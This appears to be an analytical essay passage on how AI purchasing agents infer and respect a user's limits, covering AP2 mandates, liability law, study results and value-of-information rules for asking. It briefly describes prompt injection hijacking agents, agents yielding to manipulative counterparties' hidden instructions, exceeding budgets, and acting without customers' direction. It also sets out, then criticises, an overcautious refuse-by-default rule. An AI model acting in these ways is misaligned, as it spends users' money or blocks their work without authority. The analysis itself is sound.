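A strict answer is that an agent should treat whatever it does not know to be permitted as forbidden. The argument runs as follows:

1. An agent may spend a user's money, or commit the user in other ways, only with the user's authority.
2. Authority comes from what the user has said or done, and not from what the user would like.
3. If the agent can't trace an act to something the user has said or done, it doesn't know that it has authority.
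4. When the agent doesn't know, refraining is the safer mistake.

So the agent should refrain until the user gives permission.

Few people would dispute the first premise outside an emergency, and the second is the Restatement's position. The fourth has a long history in computer security. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended that systems refuse access unless a rule grants it, because people make mistakes when they write such rules. When someone forgets to grant a permission, a user complains and somebody fixes it, but when someone forgets to write a ban, the system lets people in and perhaps nobody notices. Similarly, a manager will hear about a purchase the agent refused to make on the office card, but may never spot one it shouldn't have made.

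The usual reply is that such an agent would be useless. To buy offer A, the agent has to choose a model, accept the supplier's terms, give a contact number, pick a delivery slot and turn down an extended warranty, none of which the manager mentioned. If the agent stops at each step, the manager could have ordered the projector faster alone. If it asks about each one, the manager will soon be tapping "yes" without reading, which is hardly better evidence of what the manager wants than the agent's own guess. The rule would then undermine the permissions it relies on. And because a client is coming on Thursday, wrongly holding back is no safer than acting without permission.

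This reply refutes the version of the rule that counts only express permission, but it is much weaker if the third premise also counts implied authority. The delivery slot and contact number are then incidental to buying a projector, so the agent can handle them without asking. The $180 screen and a three-year lease are not incidental, so they need the user's approval. The agent can also put several doubts into one message, such as "Projector A costs $1,450, comes from the usual supplier and can be returned. Shall I buy it?" A "yes" covers the price, the seller and the return terms.

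How sure the agent must be that an act is incidental is still disputed. The Restatement's treatment of grave consequences suggests a sliding standard, under which a reasonable inference is enough for a $12 cable but not for a purchase that could cost the office $1,450. That seems right, though someone must still decide when an inference is no longer enough, and an agent that always classed its own next step as incidental would escape the rule.

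### What a signed mandate can prove

Payment companies have instead asked what record would convince a shop or a bank that the user agreed. Google created the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to provide such a record, and has since handed work on the specification to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in. One of the principles in the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action".

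The basic record is a mandate, a digitally signed statement of what the user has approved. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the seller. A payment mandate covers how it may pay and goes to the companies that handle the money. If the manager is available, the manager sees the finished order and signs for exactly that. If the manager is about to go into a meeting, the process has more steps:

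1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates that list the limits on the purchase.
2. A screen controlled by ordinary software, with no language model involved, shows them to the manager, who approves them, for example with a fingerprint.
3. The agent assembles an order, and the seller signs a description of it.
4. The agent signs "closed" mandates that tie this order to the limits the manager approved.
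5. The seller checks the order against the checkout mandate. The company that holds the card details checks the payment mandate before it releases them.

The standard limits cover some of what the manager might insist on.

| What the manager might insist on | Standard limit in AP2 |
|---|---|
| Costs no more than $1,500 | Maximum amount |
| Comes from the usual supplier | List of allowed merchants |
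| Arrives by Thursday | None (only the payment date) |
| Can be returned | None |

A mandate with only the first limit would allow all three offers. Adding the second limit would exclude B but not C. Limits on goods use product numbers, so a mandate for "a projector" has to either list every acceptable model or leave the choice of goods open.

Developers can define new types of limit, such as "must accept returns". But software that doesn't recognise a limit must treat the order as failing it, and the seller can then bring the manager back to approve the order in person. The protocol in effect applies the permitted-only rule to any limit it can't check. In the documentation's sample order, the seller's signed description includes the words "30-day returns", but no standard limit uses this information.

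If everything works, the mandates and receipts show what the user approved, what the seller offered and whether anyone altered either record. They don't show whether the approved limits match what the user wanted. AP2's technical specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has the agent write the mandates after determining what the user wants, but leaves how it determines this "outside of the scope of this specification". The agent therefore still has to infer the limits, but does so before the user signs. Suppose it drafts "up to $1,500, any seller" and the manager signs on the way to a meeting. The agent buys B, every check passes, and the office has signed evidence that its manager allowed the purchase. Luitel suggests that the agent's provider should keep the original request with the approved limits so that an investigator can compare them.

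Mandates are better at limiting damage. The AP2 documentation treats every agent as a potential attacker, on the assumption that nobody can reliably stop prompt injection, in which text on a web page hijacks an agent. A hijacked agent with a $1,500 mandate can still make a bad purchase, but it can't spend $5,000. The specification also recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, and those in the documentation's examples last an hour.

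### Who bears the loss

The protocol's records can be used as evidence in a dispute, but its designers leave the procedure for resolving disputes to others. For now, the user often loses. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, from November 2026, compares an agent to a person to whom the user has given a credit card. If that person buys the wrong thing, the bank still regards the payment as authorised. The article relies largely on Aaron Painter, who heads an identity-checking company and so has an interest in the problem. But the comparison fits American credit card law, which caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50 and counts use as unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit from it. Apparent authority depends on what an outsider could reasonably conclude from the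 user's conduct. A seller who receives a working card from the manager's own account could reasonably conclude that the purchase was authorised, and the office benefits from the purchase if it keeps the projector.

According to Kiplinger, American Express is currently the only card provider that protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI. *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (Kahn, June 2026) reports on an industry panel where Courtney Robinson of Akoya, a company that connects banks with financial apps, called liability "wide open" and said that companies were settling it between themselves. Another panellist, Matt Maher, expected sellers to face complaints whatever their terms said, and would ask the Gap for a refund if an agent bought an unwanted blazer there.

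The AI AGENT Act, which the Office of Sen. Mark Warner published as a discussion draft in June 2026, would give users' unstated limits some legal force. It would let consumers appoint AI agents to act for them on large online platforms. An agent could not handle a user's purchases in a way that is "inconsistent with the directions or reasonable expectations of the user", even if the provider's terms of service said otherwise. The agent would also need the user's express and specific permission before passing its authority to another company's AI system. The draft applies only to platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers, so it might cover the marketplace that lists offer B but probably not the office's usual supplier.

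Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on July 21. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that this version also requires agents to follow users' instructions and expectations, and to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. Companies that break these rules could face civil penalties. But the firm notes that the bill does not address when an agent's purchase legally binds the user, or how consumers, sellers, platforms and providers should share the loss when an agent acts without authority. The firm gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than they expected.

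The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) is not law. The U.S. Senate's record of the bill lists Warner as the only sponsor and shows that it was referred to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Unless Congress passes the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and someone will have to reintroduce it.

In October, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that major US banks were finding outside AI agents in customers' accounts. In most cases the customer had given the agent a username and password, which most banks' rules forbid, so the agent had the customer's authorisation but not the bank's. In other cases, agents had phoned call centres or appeared to act independently of the customer's instructions. These accounts come from unnamed sources. Morgan Stanley denied having seen "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", though the sources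 said it had begun blocking outside agents. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were also restricting them. Most banks already let agents view accounts but not move money, or were heading towards that policy.

Many of the banks could not tell whether a customer had directed an agent's actions. An agent that logs in with the customer's password looks like the customer, and it presents no mandate for the bank to check.

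## Budget, counterparty, timing and risk compared

A manager can write a maximum price and a list of sellers into a standard AP2 mandate, but not a delivery date or a right to return. Many limits are never written into a mandate, and where an agent should look for them depends on their kind. An office may keep its spending thresholds in a policy document and its deadlines in a calendar, but have no record of how large a loss the manager would tolerate. Mistakes also vary in severity. Paying slightly too much is a nuisance, but a projector that arrives on Friday is useless for Thursday's presentation.

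### Budget

The budget is how much the manager has let the agent spend, or its permission to spend. It is easy to confuse with two other amounts. Ability to pay is the most the office could pay, which on this card is $5,000. Willingness to pay is the most the office would pay for a projector rather than go without one.

Suppose again that a working projector on Thursday is worth $3,000 to the office. An agent that treats the office's ability to pay as the budget may spend $4,900 on a cinema-grade model. An agent that treats willingness to pay as the budget would pay $2,900 for offer A if the supplier asked that much, since the office would still gain $100. The manager would probably object to both. If the agent guesses too low, it buys C or nothing, and everyone notices the problem on Thursday morning. Overspending is easier to miss, because the manager may never learn that the projector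 cost twice what it had to.

The best evidence of permission is a purchasing policy, an approval threshold or an order that someone sent back as too expensive. The price of the dead projector also helps, since it is probably close to what the manager had in mind. The card limit is poor evidence because it covers everything the office buys. A defensible default is to spend around the ordinary price of the item requested, including delivery and fees, and to seek approval for anything well above it. Under that rule, the agent could buy A without asking if comparable projectors cost about $1,400, but not if the dead one cost $600.

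The budget may belong to someone other than the user. If the purchasing policy lets the manager approve up to $1,000, the manager can't authorize the agent to buy A, even if A is affordable and worth its price and the manager wants to say yes. The agent needs an answer from someone who can approve $1,450.

Purchases that look reasonable one at a time can also add up to too much. A projector may lead to a ceiling bracket, a spare lamp and a $40 monthly support plan, which over a year costs as much as offer C. FINRA, which regulates American brokers under government oversight, addresses a similar problem in *2111. Suitability*. The rule requires a broker to have good reason to believe that a series of recommended trades is not excessive when taken together, even if each trade is suitable in isolation. FINRA gives no single test of excess but mentions how quickly the account turns over and how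 much the trading costs relative to the account's value. An agent that doesn't know the office's budget could compare its running total with what the office usually spends in a month.

An agent that knows the budget may still exceed it. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) studied buyer and seller agents negotiating with each other, with buyers given a fixed budget. Buyers sometimes accepted deals above it, and the problem was worse when the budget was low. With high budgets, buyers often overpaid after a seller had asked early in the conversation how much they could spend.

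### How an agent's shopping reveals the budget

A seller may not need to ask about budget to learn it. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, tested how much a seller could learn from the way an agent shops. A buyer agent exchanged up to four rounds of messages with a seller agent that stocked five pairs of wireless headphones, priced from $49.99 to $399.99. The seller had instructions not to bring up budget.

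In 360 conversations, the buyer agent had a maximum budget in dollars and an instruction to keep it secret. In another 360, it had only a description of the consumer. One consumer was a graduate student for whom "every dollar matters", and another was an audiophile who had spent thousands of dollars on a home listening system. Alavi and Nozari had privately matched each of the six descriptions to one of the six budgets. A separate agent then read each conversation, without seeing the seller's catalogue, and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

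| Intended maximum | Average estimate, agent had a description | Average estimate, agent had a secret figure |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $88 | $111 |
| $100 | $104 | $155 |
| $150 | $163 | $185 |
| $200 | $260 | $185 |
| $300 | $377 | $211 |
| $500 | $510 | $222 |

The estimate rose by about $1.00 for every extra dollar the consumer would pay when the buyer agent worked from a description, but by only $0.21 when it had a secret figure. The student's agent deliberated over a $40 difference between two models, while the audiophile's agent asked about driver impedance and didn't object to a price of $399.99.

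Alavi and Nozari tested whether the result could be explained by the agents announcing who they were shopping for. When they removed every mention of jobs, hobbies, possessions and finances from the finished conversations, the estimate still rose by $0.93 per dollar. In another check, they rewrote the descriptions without any financial vocabulary before the agents began shopping, and the estimate rose by $0.85 per dollar.

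An agent that has inferred a budget from an office's habits is in much the same position as the agents with descriptions. If it concludes that the manager is thrifty and shops accordingly, it can disclose the budget without mentioning a number. Alavi and Nozari call this a consequence of faithful delegation, because the agent reveals the consumer's circumstances by acting on them.

The experiment probably makes the seller's job look easier than it is. Claude Haiku 4.5 played every part, so the agent that made the estimates had the same assumptions as the buyer agent about how students and audiophiles shop. The intended maximums were the researchers' labels for fictional people, and three different descriptions meant to suggest $300 produced average estimates of $290, $386 and $480. Alavi and Nozari argue that no instruction to the agent can stop the leak, but they tested deleting phrases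 afterwards and did not try telling an agent given a description to shop like an average customer.

They propose three defences: an intermediary that turns the description into a generic query, a persona that changes between sessions, and a service that pools buyers so that a seller can't link a conversation to one person. All three reduce personalisation. When sellers post their prices, as with the projector, an agent can avoid most of the problem by comparing offers without starting a conversation.

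### Counterparty

The reasons for a counterparty limit may have nothing to do with the product. The manager may not trust the seller to deliver. The manager's sister may own the seller, or the seller may pay the agent's developer a commission, and either would be a conflict of interest. The office may not want a particular firm to know its address or its clients. The law may forbid the deal, as American sanctions forbid deals with listed people and companies.

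The reasons a user might avoid a seller leave different kinds of evidence. Sanctions lists are public, so an agent can check a seller's name against them. Approved-supplier lists and past orders are some evidence of which suppliers the user trusts, although an office may have kept to one supplier out of habit. Conflicts of interest leave the least evidence, because a ledger doesn't record who is related to whom.

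An agent that is too strict about sellers might miss the $910 saving on offer B, but one that is too lax gives a stranger the office's money and delivery address. The second mistake is harder to repair because the agent can't take back the address. A defensible default is therefore to use sellers the office already knows and get the manager's approval for a new one, though that approval doesn't lift legal bars.

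Even an honest seller wants a higher price than the buyer does. Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, released in May 2026, tests how well agents represent a user against a counterparty with opposing interests. In the marketplace test, the buyer agent has its user's maximum price and the seller agent has its own minimum. The seller always opens above the buyer's maximum, and the two have up to ten rounds to agree.

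The outcome score measures how much of the gap between the seller's lowest acceptable price and the user's highest the buyer wins. If the seller would accept $1,000 and the user would pay $1,500, a deal at $1,000 scores 1, a deal at $1,250 scores 0.5 and a deal at $1,500 scores 0. The diligence score is the share of the agent's decisions that match those of a simple rule-based advocate, which gathers information first, opens with an offer that favours the user, and concedes only after trying better options.

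In the calendar test, a user's agent handles a meeting request from another agent. It knows how much the user values each time slot, and the other side values the slots in the opposite order. At least three slots are free for both, but the first request always clashes with something in the user's calendar.

Microsoft Research tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, always against Gemini 3 Flash. All four finished nearly every task, but their outcome scores in the marketplace were at or near zero. GPT-4.1 scored below 0.5 on both outcome and diligence in 95% of marketplace tasks. The other three bargained diligently in about 90% of theirs and still got poor deals.

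The models did better on calendar tasks. Every model combined a good outcome with diligence in more than half of them, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 90%. Microsoft Research also reports average calendar outcomes below the midpoint, which is hard to reconcile with that 90% unless most of the good outcomes barely qualified as good. Telling agents to consult every source and press for the best result raised GPT-5.4's outcome score by 0.21 on calendars and 0.12 in the marketplace, but hardly changed GPT-4.1's.

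These agents knew the user's maximum from the start, so they didn't have to infer anything. They mostly stayed within it but gave up nearly all the possible savings below it. An inferred budget could lead to the same result if the agent treats the cap as its target price. Newer models may bargain better, and *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) has already adapted both tests to train small models. The benchmark also treats every encounter as a one-off, but the office will need its usual supplier again next month, so the manager may not want the agent to drive the hardest possible bargain.

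Some counterparties try to manipulate the agent. In further tests involving calendars, three models rarely refused to deal with manipulative agents, and their outcomes dropped substantially. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only exception. Microsoft reports that the agents gave way to appeals to authority, claims about what others had done, fear of missing out, and hidden instructions. A counterparty limit is therefore hardest to apply when the main evidence about a seller comes from that seller. If the marketplace seller writes that the office has bought from it before, the agent should check the ledger and give the message almost no weight.

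### Timing

A timing limit may set a deadline, rule out acting too early, or end a permission the user gave earlier. The evidence usually comes from calendars, order cut-off times and delivery estimates, though the deadline itself is seldom on the calendar. If the presentation starts at nine on Thursday and someone has to mount the projector first, the projector must arrive by the end of Wednesday's working day, and a delivery at eight that evening is too late.

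The calendar entry raised the probability of a Thursday deadline from 20% to 75%, which made A a better buy than C. That calculation assumed A would arrive on time. Suppose instead that the usual supplier meets its promised date nine times in ten and a ruined presentation still costs the office $3,000.

| | Before reading the calendar | After reading the calendar |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a Thursday deadline | 20% | 75% |
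| Expected loss from lateness, offer A | $60 | $225 |
| Expected loss from lateness, offer C | $600 | $2,250 |
| Reduction in expected loss from choosing A | $540 | $2,025 |
| Extra price of A | $970 | $970 |
| Better buy | C | A |

The calendar entry still changes the choice from C to A. Once the agent has read it, A is worth its extra price if it has more than about a 43% chance of arriving on time. An agent that can't read the calendar, or doesn't think to, would buy C and have no reason to suspect a mistake.

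Acting too early can also go wrong. Suppose the supplier will deliver A on Wednesday if the agent orders by 5 p.m. on Tuesday. Ordering on Monday morning gains nothing unless stock is running low. Before Tuesday's deadline, the manager might discover that the old projector is still under guarantee, or the client might cancel. If there is a 10% chance that the office will no longer need a projector, ordering B early wastes $54 on average, because the office can't return it. Ordering A early risks little more than the return postage.

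The two errors suggest different rules for choosing an offer and for paying. The agent should choose an offer that meets the earliest plausible deadline, because a later purchase can't make up for a missed presentation. It should then pay at the last safe moment, after checking that nothing has changed.

That last check matters most when the user has already said yes. Suppose the manager approves A on Monday, and on Tuesday the client moves the meeting to the following week. The price and the seller haven't changed, but the reason for paying an extra $970 has gone. The Restatement's test depends on what the agent reasonably believes when it acts, and an agent that has seen the new date can hardly believe that the manager still wants A. Similarly, the EU's detailed rules for investment firms, which Britain carried into its own law as *SECTION 3 Assessment of suitability and appropriateness*,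 let a firm rely on what a client has told it unless the firm knows, or ought to know, that the information is "manifestly out of date". It is less clear what the agent should do if the new date is only tentative. The original approval may still hold, and because A can be returned, it would be the safer purchase if the manager can't be reached.

### Risk

A risk limit may depend on who would bear a possible loss, as well as on its size and likelihood. If A is faulty, the supplier refunds the price, but if B is faulty, the office may be left with a broken projector and no refund.

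For offer B, the final sale is the smaller part of the risk. Suppose the office is certain to need a projector on Thursday, and that one in 10 projectors from unknown sellers doesn't work, compared with one in 50 from the usual supplier.

| | Offer A | Offer B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a faulty projector | 2% | 10% |
| Price lost if faulty | $0 | $540 |
| Cost of a ruined presentation | $3,000 | $3,000 |
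| Expected loss | $60 | $354 |

Only $54 of B's expected loss comes from the missing refund. The other $300 comes from the risk to the presentation, which a right of return wouldn't reduce. B's expected loss is $294 higher than A's, but its price is $910 lower, so an agent that looks only at averages would buy B unless the chance of a fault exceeded about 27%. A manager who couldn't face the client with a dead projector a second time might well choose A anyway. The agent can't infer that risk limit from the prices.

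Regulators do not let investment advisers guess at a client's attitude to risk. Under FINRA's rule, a broker must make reasonable efforts to find out a customer's age, finances, time horizon, need for ready cash and risk tolerance, among other things. The broker may skip one only by documenting specific reasons it is irrelevant. Since June 2020, a federal standard, Regulation Best Interest, has replaced the rule for most recommendations to retail customers.

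European law is more explicit. Under Article 25 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, an advisory firm "shall obtain" the client's risk tolerance and ability to bear losses. If the firm doesn't get the necessary information, the detailed rules forbid it to recommend anything. An official answer reproduced by Better Regulation applies this ban to clients who won't fully disclose their finances. The firm also may not trade if none of the available investments is suitable, and using an automated system does not reduce its responsibility.

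Article 25 lets a firm skip these checks when a client has chosen a simple investment themselves and only wants the firm to carry out the order. The firm must clearly warn the client that it hasn't made the checks. A user who writes "buy offer B" is in a similar position to that client. The office manager, however, left the choice to the agent, so the agent's task is closer to advice.

None of these rules applies to projectors, and a manager who had to complete a risk questionnaire before every errand would stop delegating. But the distinction between risk tolerance and the ability to bear losses applies well to agents. Someone may be happy to gamble money they can't afford to lose, and FINRA forbids a broker to recommend an investment without good reason to believe the customer can afford it. An agent also needs to know both the user's risk tolerance and their ability to bear losses, but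 may be able to estimate only the latter from bank balances and invoices.

### How well language models judge risk tolerance

Language models can make a reasonable first guess about someone's attitude to risk. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) reports that models accurately sorted fictional people into risk-seeking and risk-averse in its simpler tasks. Thorsten Hens and Trine Nordlie compared risk profiles produced by ChatGPT and Bard with those produced by bankers, and found no significant difference in about half the cases, according to a University of Zurich summary. The chatbots often relied on simple rules and missed important details about the client.

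Guesses from a profile can also reflect stereotypes. *Evaluating AI for Finance* (Chawla, Bhutada and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o gave higher risk scores to Nigerian and Indonesian profiles, and that no model tested scored people consistently across regions and demographic groups. An agent that inferred a risk limit from a user's nationality would probably be wrong, and the inference would be hard to defend.

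Talking to the user helps, though not always enough. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, had 64 people play investors after working out the investors' preferences from a short story. Model advisers often drew out those preferences as well as a human adviser did, but struggled when the investor's needs conflicted. Participants preferred an extroverted adviser even though it gave worse advice, so a user's satisfaction is weak evidence that an agent has found the right limit.

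Models tend to rely too heavily on a user's stated risk tolerance. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) asked four OpenAI models to build portfolios for 1,000 invented clients, then fitted simple statistical models to see which facts about the clients predicted the portfolios. For most of the OpenAI models, stated risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, and income had minimal influence. GPT-5.4 weighted the facts more evenly. An agent that relied this heavily on risk tolerance would take the risk the user had accepted but overlook whether the user could afford the loss.

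Even stated answers about risk can be unreliable. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) uses a US survey that asked 3,712 people the same question about financial risk in 2007 and 2009, and 41% chose a different answer the second time. The researchers gave seven current models the details of 800 of the surveyed households, once with each answer and with everything else unchanged. When the answer had changed, the recommended share of stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. Asking the same question twice with the same answer moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

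The 2008 financial crisis fell between the two surveys, which gave some people reason to change their minds. But the advice changed about as much on average in a second data set, where people answered six months apart with no crisis in between.

Bakshi and colleagues tried three remedies. Warning the models that such answers are unreliable made most of them steadier, but it also raised the recommended share of stocks from 4% to 22% for clients who had refused to take any risk, even though they had stated the clearest limit. Adding people's answers to three more questions about investing made the advice more cautious and made it swing less, but in most models the differences between people shrank about as much. Asking one clarifying question worked much better. In a test with scripted replies, clients who had picked the wrong answer by mistake got advice that was off by 33.5 points on average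 if the model answered at once, and by 1.9 points if it first asked about the change. When clients confirmed that they had changed their minds, the models still followed the new answer. This is a best case, because the researchers supplied the question and every reply was clear.

If the user has said nothing about risk, the model's own tendencies may determine how much risk the agent takes. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that every model it tested is risk-averse, to a degree that varies by developer, and warns that this may not suit the task a user delegates. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) found that Llama leaned towards low risk by default, Gemini was moderately risky and very consistent, and GPT was moderately aggressive and the most variable. An office that switched its agent to another model could therefore find it more willing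 to buy from strangers, even though the office's own risk tolerance was the same.

A sensible default is for the agent to take small risks on its own judgement and ask whenever the worst loss would be large for whoever bears it. This becomes difficult when someone other than the user bears the loss. A manager might be relaxed about B, while the office pays for it and a colleague has to face the client. In a similar situation, where one person represents another, the detailed EU rules require the firm to consider the client's finances and objectives and the representative's knowledge and experience. By analogy, the agent should measure the loss against what the office can absorb and explain it in terms the manager understands.

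### When limits conflict

| Limit | Where to look first | Worse mistake | Default | Hard case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Purchasing policy, price of the old item | Overspending that nobody notices | Ordinary price including fees, with a running total | The user can't approve the amount |
| Counterparty | Approved suppliers, past orders, sanctions lists | Giving money or data to the wrong party | Known sellers, with approval for new ones | The evidence comes from the seller |
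| Timing | Calendar, order cut-off times | Missing the deadline | Meet the earliest plausible deadline, pay at the last safe moment | The reason for an approval has gone |
| Risk | The user's answers and finances | A loss that someone can't absorb | Ask if the worst loss would be large | Someone else bears the loss |

These defaults can favor different offers. Only A and B arrive in time for Thursday, but A may cost too much and B comes from a seller the office may not trust. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the manager has a cap below $1,450, a 30% chance that the office bars unknown sellers, and a 30% chance that it bars final sales. A then has a 70% chance of respecting every limit. B could break either office rule, so its chance is 49% if the rules are independent and 70% if offices with one rule always have the other. C would miss a Thursday deadline, which has a 75% probability, so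 its chance is 25%.

On these numbers, A is at least as good as either alternative. But the calculation treats exceeding a cap by $50 as no better than exceeding it by $750, and it doesn't show which limit the manager would rather relax. It also leaves out who has the authority to relax each limit. Nobody in the office can waive a legal bar, and if the finance director set the spending threshold, the manager can't waive that either. The manager can settle a conflict between a budget and a deadline that they set themselves.

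The EU's rule that investment firms should not trade when nothing is suitable works poorly for urgent purchases. A client can usually wait a week to invest savings, but the office would have no projector on Thursday if the agent bought nothing.

Sometimes the agent can remove the conflict by looking beyond the first few offers. Suppose the usual supplier also rents out projectors for $120 a day. The office could rent one for Thursday and order C for a total of $600, which is $850 less than A, and avoid both an unknown seller and a final sale. The manager asked for a replacement, not a rental, so the agent should propose the plan before booking it.

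Meeting a deadline can also conflict with keeping information from a seller. If the agent tells the supplier about Thursday's presentation, the supplier might find a way to deliver C on Wednesday. But it would also learn that the office can't wait, and might charge more for faster delivery. The agent can reduce that risk by asking, without mentioning the client, whether C could arrive by Wednesday.

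## When asking is worth the interruption

Under several of these defaults, the agent has to stop and ask the manager. A question takes the manager's attention and may delay the order, so the agent needs a way to tell whether it is worth asking. Decision theorists worked out a rule for this in the 1960s, and researchers have recently adapted it to language models.

### The value of an answer

An answer is useful only if it could change what the agent does. If the agent would buy offer A whatever the manager replied, asking about the price would waste the manager's time. Under the rule, the agent therefore compares the best it can do now with the best it can expect to do after hearing the reply.

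Let θ stand for what the manager wants, which the agent doesn't know. The agent gives each possibility a probability, b(θ). An action is a, and U(θ, a) is how good that action is for a manager who wants θ. An agent that acts now takes the action with the highest expected value, which is worth

V(b) = max over a of [ Σ b(θ) × U(θ, a) ], summed over every θ

Suppose the agent asks a question first and hears the answer y. It updates b to the posterior b_y, and its best decision is now worth V(b_y). It can't know the answer in advance, so it weights each one by p(y), the probability of hearing it. The value of information is the expected improvement:

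VoI = Σ p(y) × V(b_y) − V(b), summed over every y

The agent should ask if VoI is greater than c, which measures the time the manager takes to answer and any harm from the delay, in the same units as U.

Suppose the agent's only doubt about offer A is the price. There is a 70% chance that $1,450 is acceptable, in which case buying is worth 10 points to the manager, and a 30% chance that it exceeds a cap. Not buying is worth 0. Exceeding the cap loses 5 points if the office can return the projector, as it can with offer A, but would lose 40 if the sale were final.

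| | Sale is final | Item can be returned |
|---|---|---|
| Buy without asking | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5 | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5 |
| Don't buy | 0 | 0 |
| Best decision now | 0 | 5.5 |
| Ask, then buy only if the price is acceptable | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |
| Value of asking | 7 | 1.5 |

If asking a question loses the agent 2 points, it should ask before buying the final-sale projector but buy the returnable one without asking, even though it is equally unsure about the price in both cases.

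In this example, the formula for the value of asking simplifies to the smaller of r × L and (1 − r) × 10, where r is the chance of a breach and L is the loss from a breach. Asking avoids an expected loss of r × L if the agent would otherwise have bought, and preserves an expected gain of (1 − r) × 10 if it would otherwise have refused to buy.

This partly answers the objection that an agent can't put a number on the user's losses. If there is a 30% chance of a cap and asking loses the user 2 points, the agent should ask whenever a breach would lose them more than about 6.7. Above about 23, the agent wouldn't buy without an answer anyway, so the value of asking stays at 7 whether the loss is 40 or 400. A rough estimate is therefore enough unless the loss is close to 6.7. For example, an agent that estimates a loss of 10 as 5 will buy without asking when it should have asked.

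Overlooking a limit is a worse mistake. If the agent gives a cap zero probability, it expects 10 points from buying whether or not it asks, so it calculates that asking is worth nothing, however ruinous a breach would be. The agent could reserve a little probability for limits it hasn't thought of, but this helps only when a great deal is at stake. With 2% reserved, asking about a final sale is worth 0.8 points if a breach loses 40, and 8 points if it loses 400. The question would also have to be broad enough to bring up the unknown limit. Asking "Is $1,450 all right?" won't do that if the manager objects to the seller, but showing the manager the whole order might.

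The calculation also leaves out authority. The agent needs approval for the $180 screen even if it is nearly certain the user will say yes and so would learn very little from asking.

### Confidence thresholds

How confident an agent should be before it acts without asking depends on how bad a mistake would be. If asking a question subtracts 2 points, asking about the final-sale projector is worthwhile when the chance that the price is acceptable is between 20% and 95%. For the returnable projector, the range is 20% to 60%. A simpler method is to ask whenever confidence falls below a fixed level, such as 80%. An agent using that threshold would interrupt the manager about the returnable projector at 70%, when it should just buy it. It would also buy the final-sale one at 90%, when it should ask.

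Below 20%, asking isn't worthwhile in either case because the manager will almost certainly say no. An agent using a plain threshold would also get this wrong and keep proposing purchases it expects the manager to refuse.

With other methods, the agent asks whichever question would most reduce its uncertainty, even if the question is trivial. Suppose the agent has no idea whether the manager would prefer a black projector or a white one. By the standard measure, learning the preferred colour would remove 1 bit of uncertainty, and learning whether there is a cap, which has a 30% chance, would remove 0.88. The agent would ask about the colour first.

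### Value of information in language models

In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), language models apply the rule directly. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. For each candidate question, it predicts how a user with each of those wishes would answer, then updates the probabilities for each predicted answer. It asks the question whose value most exceeds its burden on the user, or acts if no question is worth that burden.

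The researchers tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks. In the first, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals by asking yes-or-no questions, and a correct guess earned 1 point. In the second, it had to identify one of 15 diseases from real conversations between doctors and patients, and a correct diagnosis earned 10 points. In the third, it had to predict which of three flights a user would choose after seeing five of the user's earlier choices. In the fourth, it shopped for products after the researchers had deleted details from the request, such as by shortening "a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" to "a t-shirt".

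Dong and colleagues compared their method with agents that asked nothing, asked a fixed number of questions, asked when they judged it necessary, or asked until their stated confidence passed a threshold. They tuned the fixed numbers and thresholds separately for each task and question penalty, while their own method needed no tuning. It matched or beat the best of the other agents in 18 of 20 conditions. In a guessing game that mixed animals and diseases, with a low penalty per question, it scored 14.14 after penalties, against 11.49 for the best threshold.

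Gemini's scores in the mixed game show where the method failed.

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best alternative | What the best alternative did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | Asked until 90% confident |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | Asked until 90% confident |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | Always asked five questions |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | Asked until 50% confident |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | Asked nothing |

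The best threshold fell from 90% to 50% as the penalty for each question rose, so a threshold set for one penalty would have been wrong for another. But at the highest penalty, the value-of-information agent did worse than an agent that never asked. With accurate probabilities, that shouldn't happen on average, because the agent can always choose not to ask. It probably overestimated how much it would learn from asking. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals and less so for diseases, where mistakes were more serious. They may be even less accurate for an office's private rules.

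### When the user can correct the agent

A manager who receives the wrong returnable projector can say so, and the agent then learns what it would have learned by asking. The analysis so far stops at the purchase and only roughly accounts for this later correction, through the 5-point loss for a returnable projector.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built the idea into a system called REVOIR. It compares two totals:

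- value of acting = expected result now + expected result of trying again after a correction − cost of the correction
- value of asking = expected result of acting after an answer − cost of the question and the answer

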